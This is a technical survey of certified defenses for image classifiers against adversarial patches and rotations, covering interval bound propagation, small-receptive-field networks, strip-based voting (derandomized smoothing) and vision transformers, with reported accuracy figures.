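# Certified robustness to adversarial patches and geometric transformations through network structure

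## What it means to certify a classifier against patches and rotations

Certified robustness is an area of machine-learning security in which researchers try to prove that, for a given input, no attack of a stated kind can change a model's answer. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which are programs (now almost always neural networks) that take in the pixels of an image and return one label from a fixed list. The field's main test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a common input size for it is 224 by 224 pixels. The network receives a colour image of that size as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, which are the red, green and blue intensities of each pixel. It computes a score for each class from these numbers and returns the class with the highest score.

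An attacker wants the classifier to choose a wrong class. Early research mostly studied faint changes spread over the whole image, which suit someone who can edit the file, but someone standing in front of a camera can put up a sticker instead. An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image, usually a square at any position, whose pixels the attacker sets freely. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) showed that patches covering only 3% of the pixels made ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, mislabel 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet images.

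Some attacks rotate or shift the image instead of adding foreign pixels. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) searched rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image size. Under the worst combination for each picture, the accuracy of a standard ImageNet classifier fell from 76% to 31%. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, accuracy fell from 93% to 3%.

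A certificate rules out such failures for one image at a time. It is a proof that no attack within the threat model changes the classifier's answer. The threat model is the exact set of changes that the attacker may make to the input, so the guarantee depends on how one defines that set.

### The patch and the rotation as formulas

Xiang and colleagues write the patch threat model as follows. Take an image x with W by H pixels and C colour channels, and a mask p that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The attacker may submit any image of the form

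x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x″, with p ∈ P and x″ ∈ [0,1]^(W×H×C)

Here ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, x″ contains pixel values that the attacker chooses freely, and P is the set of permitted patch positions. Pixels outside the patch are unchanged. P normally contains every position in the image, including those on top of the main object, and the defender knows only an upper limit on the patch's size. The experiments in *CertMask* (2025) use the customary sizes: squares of 1%, 2% or 3% of the pixels on ImageNet, and of 0.4% or 2.4% on CIFAR-10. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that a guarantee against a square patch also covers any shape that fits inside the square, because the attacker can leave some of the square's pixels unchanged.

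A 32 by 32 patch covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 image and has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions. A computer can go through all the positions but not all the possible contents, because the patch consists of 3,072 numbers that can each take any value from 0 to 1.

The geometric threat model gives the attacker no control over individual pixels, only a parameter such as an angle θ from a fixed range. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, who want to verify networks that detect runways for landing aircraft, define the new value of the pixel at position (i, j) as

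pixel(i, j) = I( T⁻¹(i, j) ), for any θ between a lower and an upper limit

T is the rotation, shift, scaling or shear that θ specifies. Its inverse, T⁻¹, gives the point in the original image that the pixel came from. That point seldom falls exactly on the pixel grid, so the interpolation I blends the four surrounding pixels, weighting each by how near it is. Balunović, Baader and colleagues work through one pixel in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*. They place the pixels of a small handwritten digit at odd coordinates around the centre and rotate the image by −45 degrees. The pixel at (5, 1) then comes from the point (2√2, 3√2), or about (2.83, 4.24). The surrounding pixels at (1, 3), (3, 3), (1, 5) and (3, 5) receive weights of roughly 3%, 35%, 5% and 57%, and the blended value is about 0.30.

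There are finitely many whole-pixel shifts, so running the classifier on each one certifies them. Rotation angles vary continuously, so the set of rotated images is uncountable. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 angles and 25 shifts per image, which is a strong attack but doesn't prove that the classifier is robust at the angles in between.

Rotating an image leaves empty corners, so two certificates for "rotations up to 10 degrees" can cover different sets of images if the corners are filled differently. The filling can also affect how much robustness is certified. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), a study of camera movements, reports better certified robustness with padding that repeats image content than with black borders.

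### Why testing against attacks was not enough

The first defenses against patches were heuristics. Local Gradient Smoothing dims the pixels around which the image varies most sharply, because patches tend to contain abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Digital Watermarking blanks out dense clusters of pixels to which the classifier's error is unusually sensitive. Both appeared effective against attackers who did not take the defense into account.

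Chiang and colleagues then tested both defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of how a defense works. For Local Gradient Smoothing, they included the dimming step in the calculation that optimises the patch. The blanking step in Digital Watermarking has no usable gradient, so they replaced it with the identity function when computing gradients and kept the real step otherwise. With a 42 by 42 patch, accuracy dropped from 78% to 14% under Local Gradient Smoothing and from 56% to 13% under Digital Watermarking. With a 60 by 60 patch, it was 3% and 5%, respectively. These attackers could place patches only in the corners of the image, a restriction that the full threat model does not have.

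Later heuristic defenses have done better, though unevenly. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks easily defeated SAC but had little effect on PAD. PAD's result is real evidence of robustness, but only against the attacks that were tried. A certificate holds against every attack in the threat model, including those nobody has invented yet, even when the attacker knows the whole defense.

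Evaluations commonly report clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test images that the classifier labels correctly, and certified accuracy, the share that it labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Since a defense usually alters the classifier, *MRCert* (2026) defines clean accuracy separately for the defended system and for the underlying model. The difference is the accuracy lost to the defense on unattacked images.

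Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack in the threat model. Accuracy measured against an actual attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack might lower it further. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports a wide gap between the two on German traffic signs. It tests PatchCleanser, a defense that classifies copies of the image with parts masked out, against patches covering 2.4% of the pixels. With a normally trained ResNet-50, PatchCleanser certified 4.8% of the images, while accuracy under an actual patch attack was 74.6%. Training the network on masked images raised these figures to 60.0% and 85.7% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points. The worst-case accuracy of the improved system thus lies between 60.0% and 85.7%, probably below the top of that range, since the patches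 targeted the undefended model.

A low certified accuracy can mean that the classifier fails or that the proof method is too coarse to show that it does not. Either could explain the results of the case study in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. The study used a network that judges whether a runway is visible and had no robustness training. The network was certified on 16% of test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and on 1% for camera rotations of one degree.

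### How far ordinary certificates reach

Most certificates in the literature instead cover an ℓp ball, meaning all images within some ℓp distance of the original. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all 150,528 values, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single value. An ℓp certificate would also cover patches and rotations if its ball were large enough to contain them.

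The radii come from two kinds of proof, which differ in what they guarantee. A deterministic certificate is a proof in the ordinary sense. One way to get one is to build a network whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate K per unit of distance. If such a network has two classes and its output is positive for one and negative for the other, no input change smaller than the absolute value of the output divided by K can flip the answer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this method to certify 22.4% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%.

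A statistical certificate holds with high probability. It usually comes from randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the majority answer. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower confidence limit on the probability of the winning label and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, certified 48.0% of ImageNet images at radius 1, more than twice the deterministic figure, and 17.0% at radius 2. Each certificate took 10,000 runs of the network and had at most a 0.001 chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues rule out smoothing for their runway work because they need a guarantee without that chance of error.

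A patch can move an image much farther than these radii. A 32 by 32 patch controls 3,072 values, each of which can change by up to 1, so it can move the image an ℓ2 distance of up to √3,072, or about 55. Reaching that maximum requires every original value under the patch to be 0 or 1, but even over a uniform mid-grey the distance can reach about 28. An ℓ2 ball of radius 2 allows only four values to change by the full range, which is one pixel and one channel of another. The mismatch is just as bad in the ℓ∞ norm, because a patch can change a value by the whole range from 0 to 1.

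Adding more noise does not make larger radii achievable. If all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p is about 0.9993 and the radius is about 3.2σ. A radius of 55 would therefore need a σ of about 17, which is many times the difference between black and white and would erase the picture. The ball would also be the wrong shape, because at radius 55 it contains images in which every value has changed by 0.14, a change no sticker can make.

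Geometric changes pose the same problem. If an image is black on the left half and white on the right, shifting it sideways by one pixel flips one column of 224 pixels. That changes 672 values, for an ℓ2 distance of about 26. With a tenth of the contrast, the distance would still be 2.6. Real photographs are full of edges, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls such shifts a "blind spot" of ℓp threat models. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compared every CIFAR-10 test image with a scaled, rotated and shifted copy, and none of the copies fell within the usual ℓp limits.

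This blind spot matters because small shifts can change a classifier's answer. Azulay and Weiss, cited in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022), moved 1,000 validation images by a single pixel, and the classifier's top answer changed for 30% of them. Engstrom and colleagues found that robustness to small changes in pixel values is largely independent of robustness to shifts. However, a geometric attacker has very few choices. Li, Rimanic and colleagues observe in *TSS* (2020) that a rotation attacker chooses only the angle, no matter how far the rotation moves the pixels, so a proof can cover a range of angles instead of a ball around the image.

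### Bounding values or limiting reach

There are two broad ways to certify a classifier against patches and rotations. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, ranges that contain every value the network can take under attack. It succeeds if the correct class still scores highest in the worst case within those ranges. A structural certificate relies on which parts of the computation an attack can reach, or on a symmetry built into the network. For patches, the network's structure limits how many values the attacker can affect. The certificate assumes those values could be anything, and holds if the unaffected values are enough to determine the prediction.

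The second route depends on the receptive field, the region of the input that can influence one feature. A convolutional network computes each feature from a small window of the layer below, so stacking layers can widen the receptive field. Two layers with windows three wide give each output a receptive field of five inputs; if one of the windows is only one wide, the field shrinks to three. In ResNet-50 the final features have receptive fields of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the whole image, so a patch anywhere lies within the field of most features. Xiang and colleagues add that a feature depends much more on the centre of its field than on the rim, so a patch near the rim may have little effect, but a proof has to allow for a larger one.

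Smaller receptive fields reduce the number of features a patch can affect. With a patch p pixels wide, fields r wide and features s pixels apart, the patch can affect at most (p + r − 1)/s features in each direction, rounded up. For a 32-pixel patch, 17-pixel fields and a spacing of 8 pixels, that is 36 features (6 by 6) out of the 676 that fit on a 224 by 224 image. Smaller fields also reduce accuracy. A ResNet-type network with 17 by 17 fields does about as well on ImageNet as AlexNet, a much older and simpler design. Other structural defenses keep the large network and mask regions of the image, or, for rotations, build rotational symmetry into the layers.

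The first certified patch defense, by Chiang and colleagues, used bounding, which required a lot of computation. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes the voting defenses that came next, which take a vote over parts of the image, and the later masking defenses, which certified more images than the voting defenses did.

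## Interval bounds on a patched image

Chiang and colleagues based their defense on interval bound propagation, the simplest form of bound propagation, which tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) had developed the technique to train networks against small changes spread over the whole image. Adapting it to patches only requires changing the input ranges. For a fixed patch position, each pixel value inside the patch gets the range 0 to 1, because the attacker may choose any value, and each value outside it gets a zero-width range at its actual value.

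Two rules carry these ranges through the network. A linear layer, of which a convolution is a special case, computes z = Wx + b from its inputs x, with weights W and constants b. If each input lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, let c = (l + u)/2 be the midpoint and r = (u − l)/2 the half-width. Then

upper limit of z = Wc + |W|r + b

lower limit of z = Wc − |W|r + b

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The second rule covers the ReLU, the usual step between linear layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so one simply applies it to both limits. At the output, the proof succeeds for this position if the lower limit of the true class's score is at least as high as the upper limit of every rival's. The image gets a certificate if the proof succeeds at every position.

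### One neuron by hand

Suppose a neuron reads five pixels with values 0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. Its weights are 2, −1, 1, −2 and 3, and its constant is −1, so on the clean image it computes 1.1. If a patch covers the first three pixels, the other two pixels and the constant contribute −1.2 + 1.2 − 1 = −1. Each patched pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, an interval with midpoint 0.5 and half-width 0.5. Together the patched pixels contribute 0.5 × (2 − 1 + 1) = 1, plus or minus 0.5 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 2. The neuron's range is −2 to 2 before the ReLU and 0 to 2 after it.

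The width before the ReLU is 4, which is the sum of the absolute weights on the patched pixels. The original pixel values don't affect it. If an attacker could instead move all five pixels by up to 0.03, the width would be 0.06 × 9 = 0.54. Later layers multiply the widths by their absolute weights in the same way.

The range of this neuron is exact, because the attacker can reach both ends by painting the three pixels black or white. The bounds become loose when later layers combine neurons. Suppose the neuron's output h feeds two class scores, 3h + 1 for the true class and 2h for a rival. With h between 0 and 2, the true score lies between 1 and 7 and the rival's between 0 and 4. Since 1 is less than 4, the proof fails. Yet no patch can succeed, because the true class always leads by h + 1, which is at least 1. The proof fails because it pairs the lowest h for the true class with the highest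 h for the rival, and no single patch produces both.

Chiang and colleagues avoid this error in the last layer by merging the subtraction of the two scores into the final weights, which bounds h + 1 directly. The same problem occurs in earlier layers, where this fix isn't available. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) illustrates this "wrapping effect" with a square of possible values that a layer rotates by 45 degrees. Separate ranges for each coordinate can only describe an upright box, and the upright box around the tilted square is √2 times as wide. Eight such layers would return the square to its original position, but the computed ranges would be 16 times too wide.

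Because of this slack, Chiang and colleagues trained their networks on the bounds themselves. They fed the worst-case margins between the true class and its rivals into the usual classification loss, so training rewarded narrow ranges as well as correct answers. Training is unstable if it starts with full-width ranges, so they began with zero width and widened the ranges gradually over the first 121 of 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images.

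The biggest network, with five convolutional layers and 17 million weights, can reach about 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but after training for certificates against 5 by 5 patches, it classified only 47.8% of clean images correctly. A likely reason is that narrow ranges require small absolute weights, and a network with small weights responds less to details that distinguish classes.

### The cost of covering every position

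An n by n patch fits on an m by m image in (m − n + 1)² positions. A 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 image has 28 × 28 = 784 positions, and the method has to compute ranges through the whole network separately for each one. Chiang and colleagues found this tolerable when checking test images, but training on 50,000 images with 784 positions each for 200 passes through the data would require about 7.8 billion interval calculations. They estimated that this would take 360 hours for their largest network and did not attempt it.

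They tried three shortcuts. The simplest uses a few random patch positions per training image. Guided training chooses the positions with a second network, a U-net, which predicts the margin for each position and class. For each rival class, only the position with the smallest margin matters, so ten classes never require more than ten positions. Bound pooling starts with all positions but merges the ranges of neighbouring ones after an early layer, taking the highest upper limit and the lowest lower limit. The later layers then process fewer but wider ranges.

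For a four-layer network and 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, the results were as follows.

| Positions used in training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 34.0% | 25.0% | 74.4 |
| 10, guided | 36.1% | 23.0% | 3.9 |
| 10, random | 38.4% | 21.9% | 1.0 |
| 1, random | 42.7% | 11.0% | 0.6 |

Pooling blocks of 4 by 4 positions cut training time by only about a quarter and lowered certified accuracy to 20.6%. Sampling worked better because the time it saved could be used to train a larger network. With 20 random positions per image, the largest network reached 30.3% certified accuracy after 15.4 hours, more than any small network trained on all positions. Sampling does not weaken the certificates, since the final check still covers all 784 positions.

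Chiang and colleagues also found a way to avoid listing patch positions. If the attacker may change any k pixels, adjacent or not, the range of each first-layer neuron extends above and below its clean value by the sum of its k largest absolute weights. One calculation then covers every patch of up to k pixels, whatever its shape or position. The bounds are looser because each neuron is bounded using its own worst set of pixels, and no single patch can cover all those sets. On CIFAR-10, a small fully connected network reached 31.2% certified accuracy against any four changed pixels, compared with 35.5% against a 2 by 2 patch bounded position by position. Convolutional networks did much worse against four changed pixels, reaching 18.3% with 11 by 11 windows in the first layer. A small window concentrates the weights on few pixels, so four pixels can account for much of the total weight.

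### Why the method could not reach ImageNet

On a 224 by 224 image, a 32 by 32 patch has 37,249 possible positions. An interval calculation takes about as much work as two ordinary runs of the network, one for the midpoints and one for the half-widths. Xiang and colleagues measured 11.8 milliseconds for one run of ResNet-50. At that speed, checking one image one position at a time would take about 15 minutes, and checking the 50,000 validation images would take nearly 17 months. Processing positions in batches would shorten this considerably, but training would still need far more computation. One pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images with every position needs about 48 billion interval calculations. That is roughly 1,200 times as many as on CIFAR-10, and each one runs through a much larger network. Sampling 20 positions per image would also help less, because it would cover only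 0.05% of the positions, compared with 2.6% of the 784 positions on CIFAR-10.

Xiang and colleagues list the method as "computationally infeasible" on both ImageNet and ImageNette, a ten-class subset with full-size photographs. The size of the images was therefore enough to make the method infeasible, even without ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Chiang and colleagues had written that their defense was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

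Faster hardware would not have tightened the loose bounds. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, studied attackers who may change a few pixels anywhere in an image. They bounded each neuron by linear functions of the input, which keep some of the dependence between neurons that plain intervals discard. One of their CIFAR-10 networks classified 70 of 100 images correctly, and an exact verifier proved that 61 of those were robust to any change of a single pixel. The linear bounds alone certified none of the 61. For a fully connected network on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, they certified 94 of 97. The CIFAR-10 test was harsher than Chiang and colleagues' setting, because the network had been trained against attacks but not on its own bounds, and a single calculation had to cover all pixel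 positions. However, the attacker could change only one pixel, and a 32 by 32 patch covers 1,024.

### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Xiang and colleagues compared interval bounds with structural certificates on CIFAR-10 against a 5 by 5 patch, which covers 2.4% of the pixels. They list 30.8% certified accuracy for interval bounds, slightly above the 30.3% that Chiang and colleagues reported. The last two rows below are later results from *CertMask*.

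| Defense | Source of the proof | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Ranges through all layers | 47.8% | 30.8% |
| Clipped BagNet | Small receptive fields, limited scores | 84.2% | 9.3% |
| PatchGuard on BagNet | Small receptive fields, masked features | 83.9% | 47.3% |
| PatchGuard on strips of the image | Small receptive fields, masked features | 84.6% | 57.7% |
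| PatchCleanser (2022) | Masks over the image | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| CertMask (2025) | Masks over the image | 98.8% | 96.4% |

The better PatchGuard version certified almost twice as many images as interval bounds did and correctly classified far more clean images. Part of the lead in the last two rows comes from the underlying network, a vision transformer that was pretrained on ImageNet and reaches 99.0% clean accuracy without any defense. Interval bounds would not have worked on that network, because bounds through so many layers would be useless without certificate training.

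BagNet, the network in the second and third rows, is a ResNet variant with small receptive fields, so a patch affects only a few of its features. Because the proof lets those features take any value that the defense permits, the patch's effect need not be tracked through the layers. The proof then requires only the worst case of a sum over features, which is easy to compute exactly. The slack therefore stays within the affected features instead of growing from layer to layer.

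Small receptive fields also reduce computation. In the previous section's example, a 32-pixel patch could affect at most a 6 by 6 block of features, and there are 441 such blocks. The network runs once to compute all the features, and the remaining work is addition. Interval bounds need 37,249 separate calculations for the same patch.

Small receptive fields are not sufficient, since Clipped BagNet reached only 9.3%. It clips each local score to between −1 and 1, so each affected feature can add at most 2 to a wrong class's lead over the true class. The CIFAR-10 images were enlarged to 192 by 192 pixels, so the patch is about 30 pixels wide and can affect up to 36 features. The true class must then lead by more than 72 points on the unaffected features alone, which few images achieve. Xiang and colleagues attribute their own gains to detecting and masking suspicious features, which a later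 section explains, and to training with the certificate in mind. They also found that BagNet handles CIFAR-10's low resolution poorly.

One remaining advantage of interval bounds is that they don't depend on the shape of the attacked region. Chiang and colleagues trained their largest network only on squares, then recomputed the ranges for other 25-pixel shapes. Certified accuracy was 30.1% for diamonds and 29.0% for lines, compared with 30.3% for squares.

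### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Research on certified patch defenses has mostly moved away from bounds. *MRCert* divides existing methods for recovering the correct label into masking and smoothing, with no category for bounds. Exact checking is unlikely to be a practical alternative. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) proves that, for networks whose neurons output only −1 or 1, deciding whether a rectangle of freely chosen pixels can change the prediction is NP-complete, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. The proof lets the rectangle cover the whole image, so it doesn't settle how hard the problem is for small patches. If all the pixels in the rectangle must share one colour, the problem becomes easy, because each first-layer neuron switches at most once as the colour varies.

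General verifiers could in principle handle patches one position at a time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN: A Tutorial* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN, which accepts any box of input values, and a patch at a fixed position is such a box. When its linear bounds are inconclusive, the verifier splits the box and tries again on the pieces, processing tens of thousands at once on a GPU. But a 5 by 5 colour patch has 75 free values, and halving the range of each one once would produce 2⁷⁵ boxes. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains that β-CROWN instead splits the ranges of individual neurons, which tightens the bounds with modest extra computation. Neither paper tests these methods on patches.

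*Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, November 2026) presents a verifier made for patches. It divides the image into fixed groups of pixels and lets the attacker change one group by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε. The verifier allows changes to several groups at once, as long as their sizes add up to at most ε, rather than checking the groups one by one. This larger set contains every permitted attack, so a single optimisation problem covers all the groups. The verifier solves it by semidefinite programming, which tracks products of neuron values as well as the values themselves, and uses bound propagation only to supply starting ranges.

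On MNIST, the method verified 91 of 100 images for a small network trained against attacks. CROWN, a linear bound propagation technique, verified 47, and a version of CROWN combined with interval bounds verified 2. Part of the gap arises because these baselines used ordinary ℓp balls and so had to cover a larger set of attacks. On a bigger network with ordinary training, CROWN verified 84 images and the method verified 69.

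These figures are for a much weaker attacker than the one Chiang and colleagues considered. The groups contain four pixels and cannot overlap, so the guarantee does not cover a patch that straddles two of them. The 91% result limited the ℓ2 change to ε = 0.1, whereas an attacker with full control of four grey pixels can make an ℓ2 change of up to 2. Each check also considered only one wrong class, and the largest network had three hidden layers of 100 neurons.

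## Derandomized smoothing, or voting over strips of the image

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, limit a patch's influence by dividing the image instead of shrinking the network's receptive fields. Their network classifies one narrow strip at a time, and they return the class with the most votes. A small patch lies in only some of the strips, so it can change only some of the votes.

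An ablation is a copy of the image with everything removed except one strip or block. Column ablation keeps a full-height strip s pixels wide. One strip starts at each pixel column, and strips that run past the right edge wrap around to the left, so an image w pixels wide has w strips. Block ablation keeps an s by s square, which can start at any pixel. Levine and Feizi trained the network on ablated images and gave it extra input channels so that it could distinguish removed pixels from black ones.

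### How large the winning margin must be

Suppose a patch is m pixels wide and its leftmost column is i. A strip starting at column x covers columns x to x + s − 1, so it overlaps the patch when x lies between i − s + 1 and i + m − 1. That range contains m + s − 1 starting columns, the same count as for receptive fields s pixels wide and one pixel apart. Blocks must overlap the patch both horizontally and vertically, which squares the number. The largest number of votes a patch can touch, usually written Δ, is therefore

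Δ = m + s − 1 for columns

Δ = (m + s − 1)² for blocks

The proof gives the attacker full control of every touched vote. In the worst case, all Δ of them originally went to the winning class and the patch switches them all to one rival. The winner loses Δ votes and the rival gains Δ, so the lead shrinks by 2Δ. The answer cannot change if, for every rival,

votes for the winner ≥ votes for the rival + 2Δ

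Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the lower-numbered class, so the winner needs one extra vote against any lower-numbered rival. Later papers usually ignore this distinction and require a margin of more than 2Δ over every rival.

In an image 224 pixels wide, a 32 by 32 patch touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips of width 19, so the winner needs a margin of 100 votes. If the winner has 170 votes and the runner-up 40, the worst attack leaves 120 against 90, and the image is certified. If the count is 140 against 60, the worst attack leaves 90 against 110, and the certificate fails. If it is 160 against 60, the worst attack leaves a tie at 110, and the certificate depends on how the class numbers break the tie.

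The argument uses no property of the network, so any classifier can cast the votes. Some defenses for 3D shapes apply the same reasoning to subsets of points. The patch's height doesn't matter either, since a strip counts as lost if the patch touches even one of its pixels. The column certificate therefore also covers an attacker who repaints a full-height band 32 pixels wide, which is 14% of the image, compared with 2% for a 32-by-32 patch. The patch's width limits the method. With 19-pixel strips, a patch 95 pixels wide touches 113 of the 224 votes, so no margin is large enough to certify the prediction.

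The rule is pessimistic because some of the touched strips may not have voted for the winner. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* describes a tighter check that several defenses use. For each patch position, it reassigns the votes of all touched strips to the rival and recounts. In the example of 140 votes against 60, this check succeeds unless some patch position touches at least 30 more votes for the winner than for the runner-up. If the votes were spread evenly over the image, a patch would touch about 31 votes for the winner and 13 for the runner-up. The difference is only 18, so the image would get a certificate after all.

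### Counting every vote instead of sampling

The word "derandomized" refers to an earlier certificate by Levine and Feizi against sparse attacks, which change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. That method also classifies ablations, but each one keeps randomly chosen single pixels. On MNIST the best version kept 45 of 784 pixels. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose them, too many to classify, so the method runs the network on 10,000 to 100,000 random selections and certifies the result with high confidence, like other forms of randomized smoothing.

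A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 column ablations, so the network can classify all of them. The vote counts are then exact, and the certificate has no chance of error. To measure the benefit, Levine and Feizi also certified column ablation from random samples. Against 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, the sampled version certified 50.4% of validation images and the exact version certified 57.4%. Sampling adds estimation error, and with sampling they also had to assume that every vote not won by the top class went to a single rival.

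Exact counting also lets the network abstain. In the final version, a strip votes for every class whose score exceeds a threshold, which may be no class or several. The proof still holds, because a strip gives at most one vote to any class. On MNIST this raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%, probably because many strips of a handwritten digit are entirely black and would otherwise cast arbitrary votes. The change had almost no effect on CIFAR-10.

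Like Chiang and colleagues' bounds for any k changed pixels, the sparse certificate covers patches but must also guard against scattered changes. For 25 changed pixels, enough for a 5 by 5 patch, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 13.3%, compared with 57.6% for column ablation. The sparse certificate does worse because its ablations contain an attacked pixel more often. If the network receives 25 random pixels out of 1,024, the chance that at least one is attacked is about 46%. The sampled certificate requires the winner's share of the votes to exceed 50% plus that chance, or about 96%. With 50 random pixels the chance is above 50%, and no image can be certified. A strip four pixels wide contains 128 pixels, but the patch touches only 8 of the 32 strips, or 25%.

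Wider strips make each vote more accurate but let the patch touch more of them. On CIFAR-10, one-pixel strips gave 72.6% clean accuracy and 50.9% certified accuracy. Four-pixel strips gave 84.0% and 58.1%, and eleven-pixel strips gave 92.3% and 45.1%. Blocks did slightly worse than columns. Their highest certified accuracy was 56.1%, and they needed 1,024 runs of the network per image instead of 32.

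Column ablation nearly doubled the 30.3% certified accuracy of interval bounds on CIFAR-10, and training took 2.5 GPU hours instead of 15.4. Interval bounds did better on MNIST, with 60.4% certified accuracy against 52.4%. But voting also worked on ImageNet, where certifying an image took about 2.5 GPU seconds. On 1,000 test images with 42-by-42-pixel patches, Levine and Feizi reported 44.6% clean accuracy and 13.9% certified accuracy.

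### What vision transformers changed

In these ImageNet results, voting lowered clean accuracy by more than 30 points from the 76.1% of an undefended ResNet-50, and each prediction required 224 runs of the network. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain et al., 2021) improved both accuracy and speed by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, without changing the voting rule or the proof.

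A vision transformer divides the image into small squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. It labels each token with its position and processes all the tokens together. A 224 by 224 image has 196 tokens. A 19-pixel strip overlaps two or three columns of squares, so only 28 or 42 of the tokens contain any of the picture. Salman and colleagues delete the others before the main computation. The remaining tokens keep their position labels, so the network still has the strip's location. A convolutional network must process the blank pixels as well.

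Voting on a batch of 1,024 images took 149.5 seconds with a ResNet-50 and 31.5 seconds with ViT-B, a transformer with more than three times as many parameters. Using only every tenth strip cut ViT-B's time to 3.2 seconds and lowered its certified accuracy against a 2% patch from 38.3% to 36.9%. An undefended ResNet-50 classified the batch in 0.67 seconds.

Accuracy improved as well. For a 2% patch, Salman and colleagues list 44.4% clean accuracy and 14.0% certified accuracy for the original method, and 69.3% and 38.3% for their Smoothed ViT with ViT-B and 19-pixel strips. They point to attention as the reason, since it lets a transformer combine information from all its tokens in every layer. A convolutional network's receptive field grows only gradually, and most of what enters it is blank. Deleting the empty tokens does not explain the gain, because accuracy on the strips barely changed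 when the tokens were kept.

Better training and wider strips would have closed about half of the gap between 14.0% and 38.3% certified accuracy without a transformer. Salman and colleagues started from pretrained networks and stopped training before they overfitted to the strips. This brought a ResNet-50 to 51.5% clean and 18.3% certified accuracy, and training it on 37-pixel strips raised the certified figure to about 27%. At the same strip width, a convolutional network with 126 million parameters still reached only 28.1% certified accuracy, ten points below ViT-B, which has 86 million.

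*ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie, 2022) kept the transformer but changed its pretraining. It started from a masked autoencoder, a transformer trained to reconstruct images with most of their tokens missing, and so already trained on fragments. With the same strips and the same amount of further training as Smoothed ViT, this gave 70.4% clean and 40.3% certified accuracy. Doubling the further training gave 70.8% and 41.4%. A larger transformer, using every fifth strip, reached 74.1% and 45.4%. *ViP* can also detect patches by hiding small parts of the image instead of most of it.

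Salman and colleagues also confirmed on transformers that columns are the better choice, measuring up to five points lower certified accuracy with blocks on ViT-B. With 75-pixel blocks, a 32-pixel patch touches 106² = 11,236 of the 50,176 votes, or 22%, the same share as with 19-pixel columns. The blocks also show more of the image, 5,625 pixels against 4,256 for a strip. Full-height strips seem easier to classify than squares of similar area, perhaps because they pass through more parts of the scene.

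### The remaining loss and the results since 2024

An undefended ViT-B scores 81.7%, so Smoothed ViT still loses 12.4 points of clean accuracy, compared with 24.7 points for ResNet-50. Widening the strips to 37 pixels at test time cuts Smoothed ViT's loss to 8.5 points, with 73.2% clean accuracy and a nearly unchanged 38.2% certified accuracy. The wider strips raise the required margin from 100 votes to 136, but the votes become accurate enough to compensate. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, certified accuracy fell steeply for strips wider than four pixels.

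Later work has raised the figures only slightly. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) runs two certified defenses and compares their outputs to decide when to issue a warning. *MRCert* (2026) treats the voting defense from that system as the state of the art in this family and measures its accuracy at 71.4% clean and 41.2% certified. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), ViT-B with 19-pixel strips and the tighter vote count reached 70.3% clean and 41.0% certified accuracy. Adding the masking step from PatchGuard, which discards suspicious votes, raised certified accuracy to 43.5% but lowered clean accuracy to 68.9%. The table gives the ImageNet results for a 2% patch.

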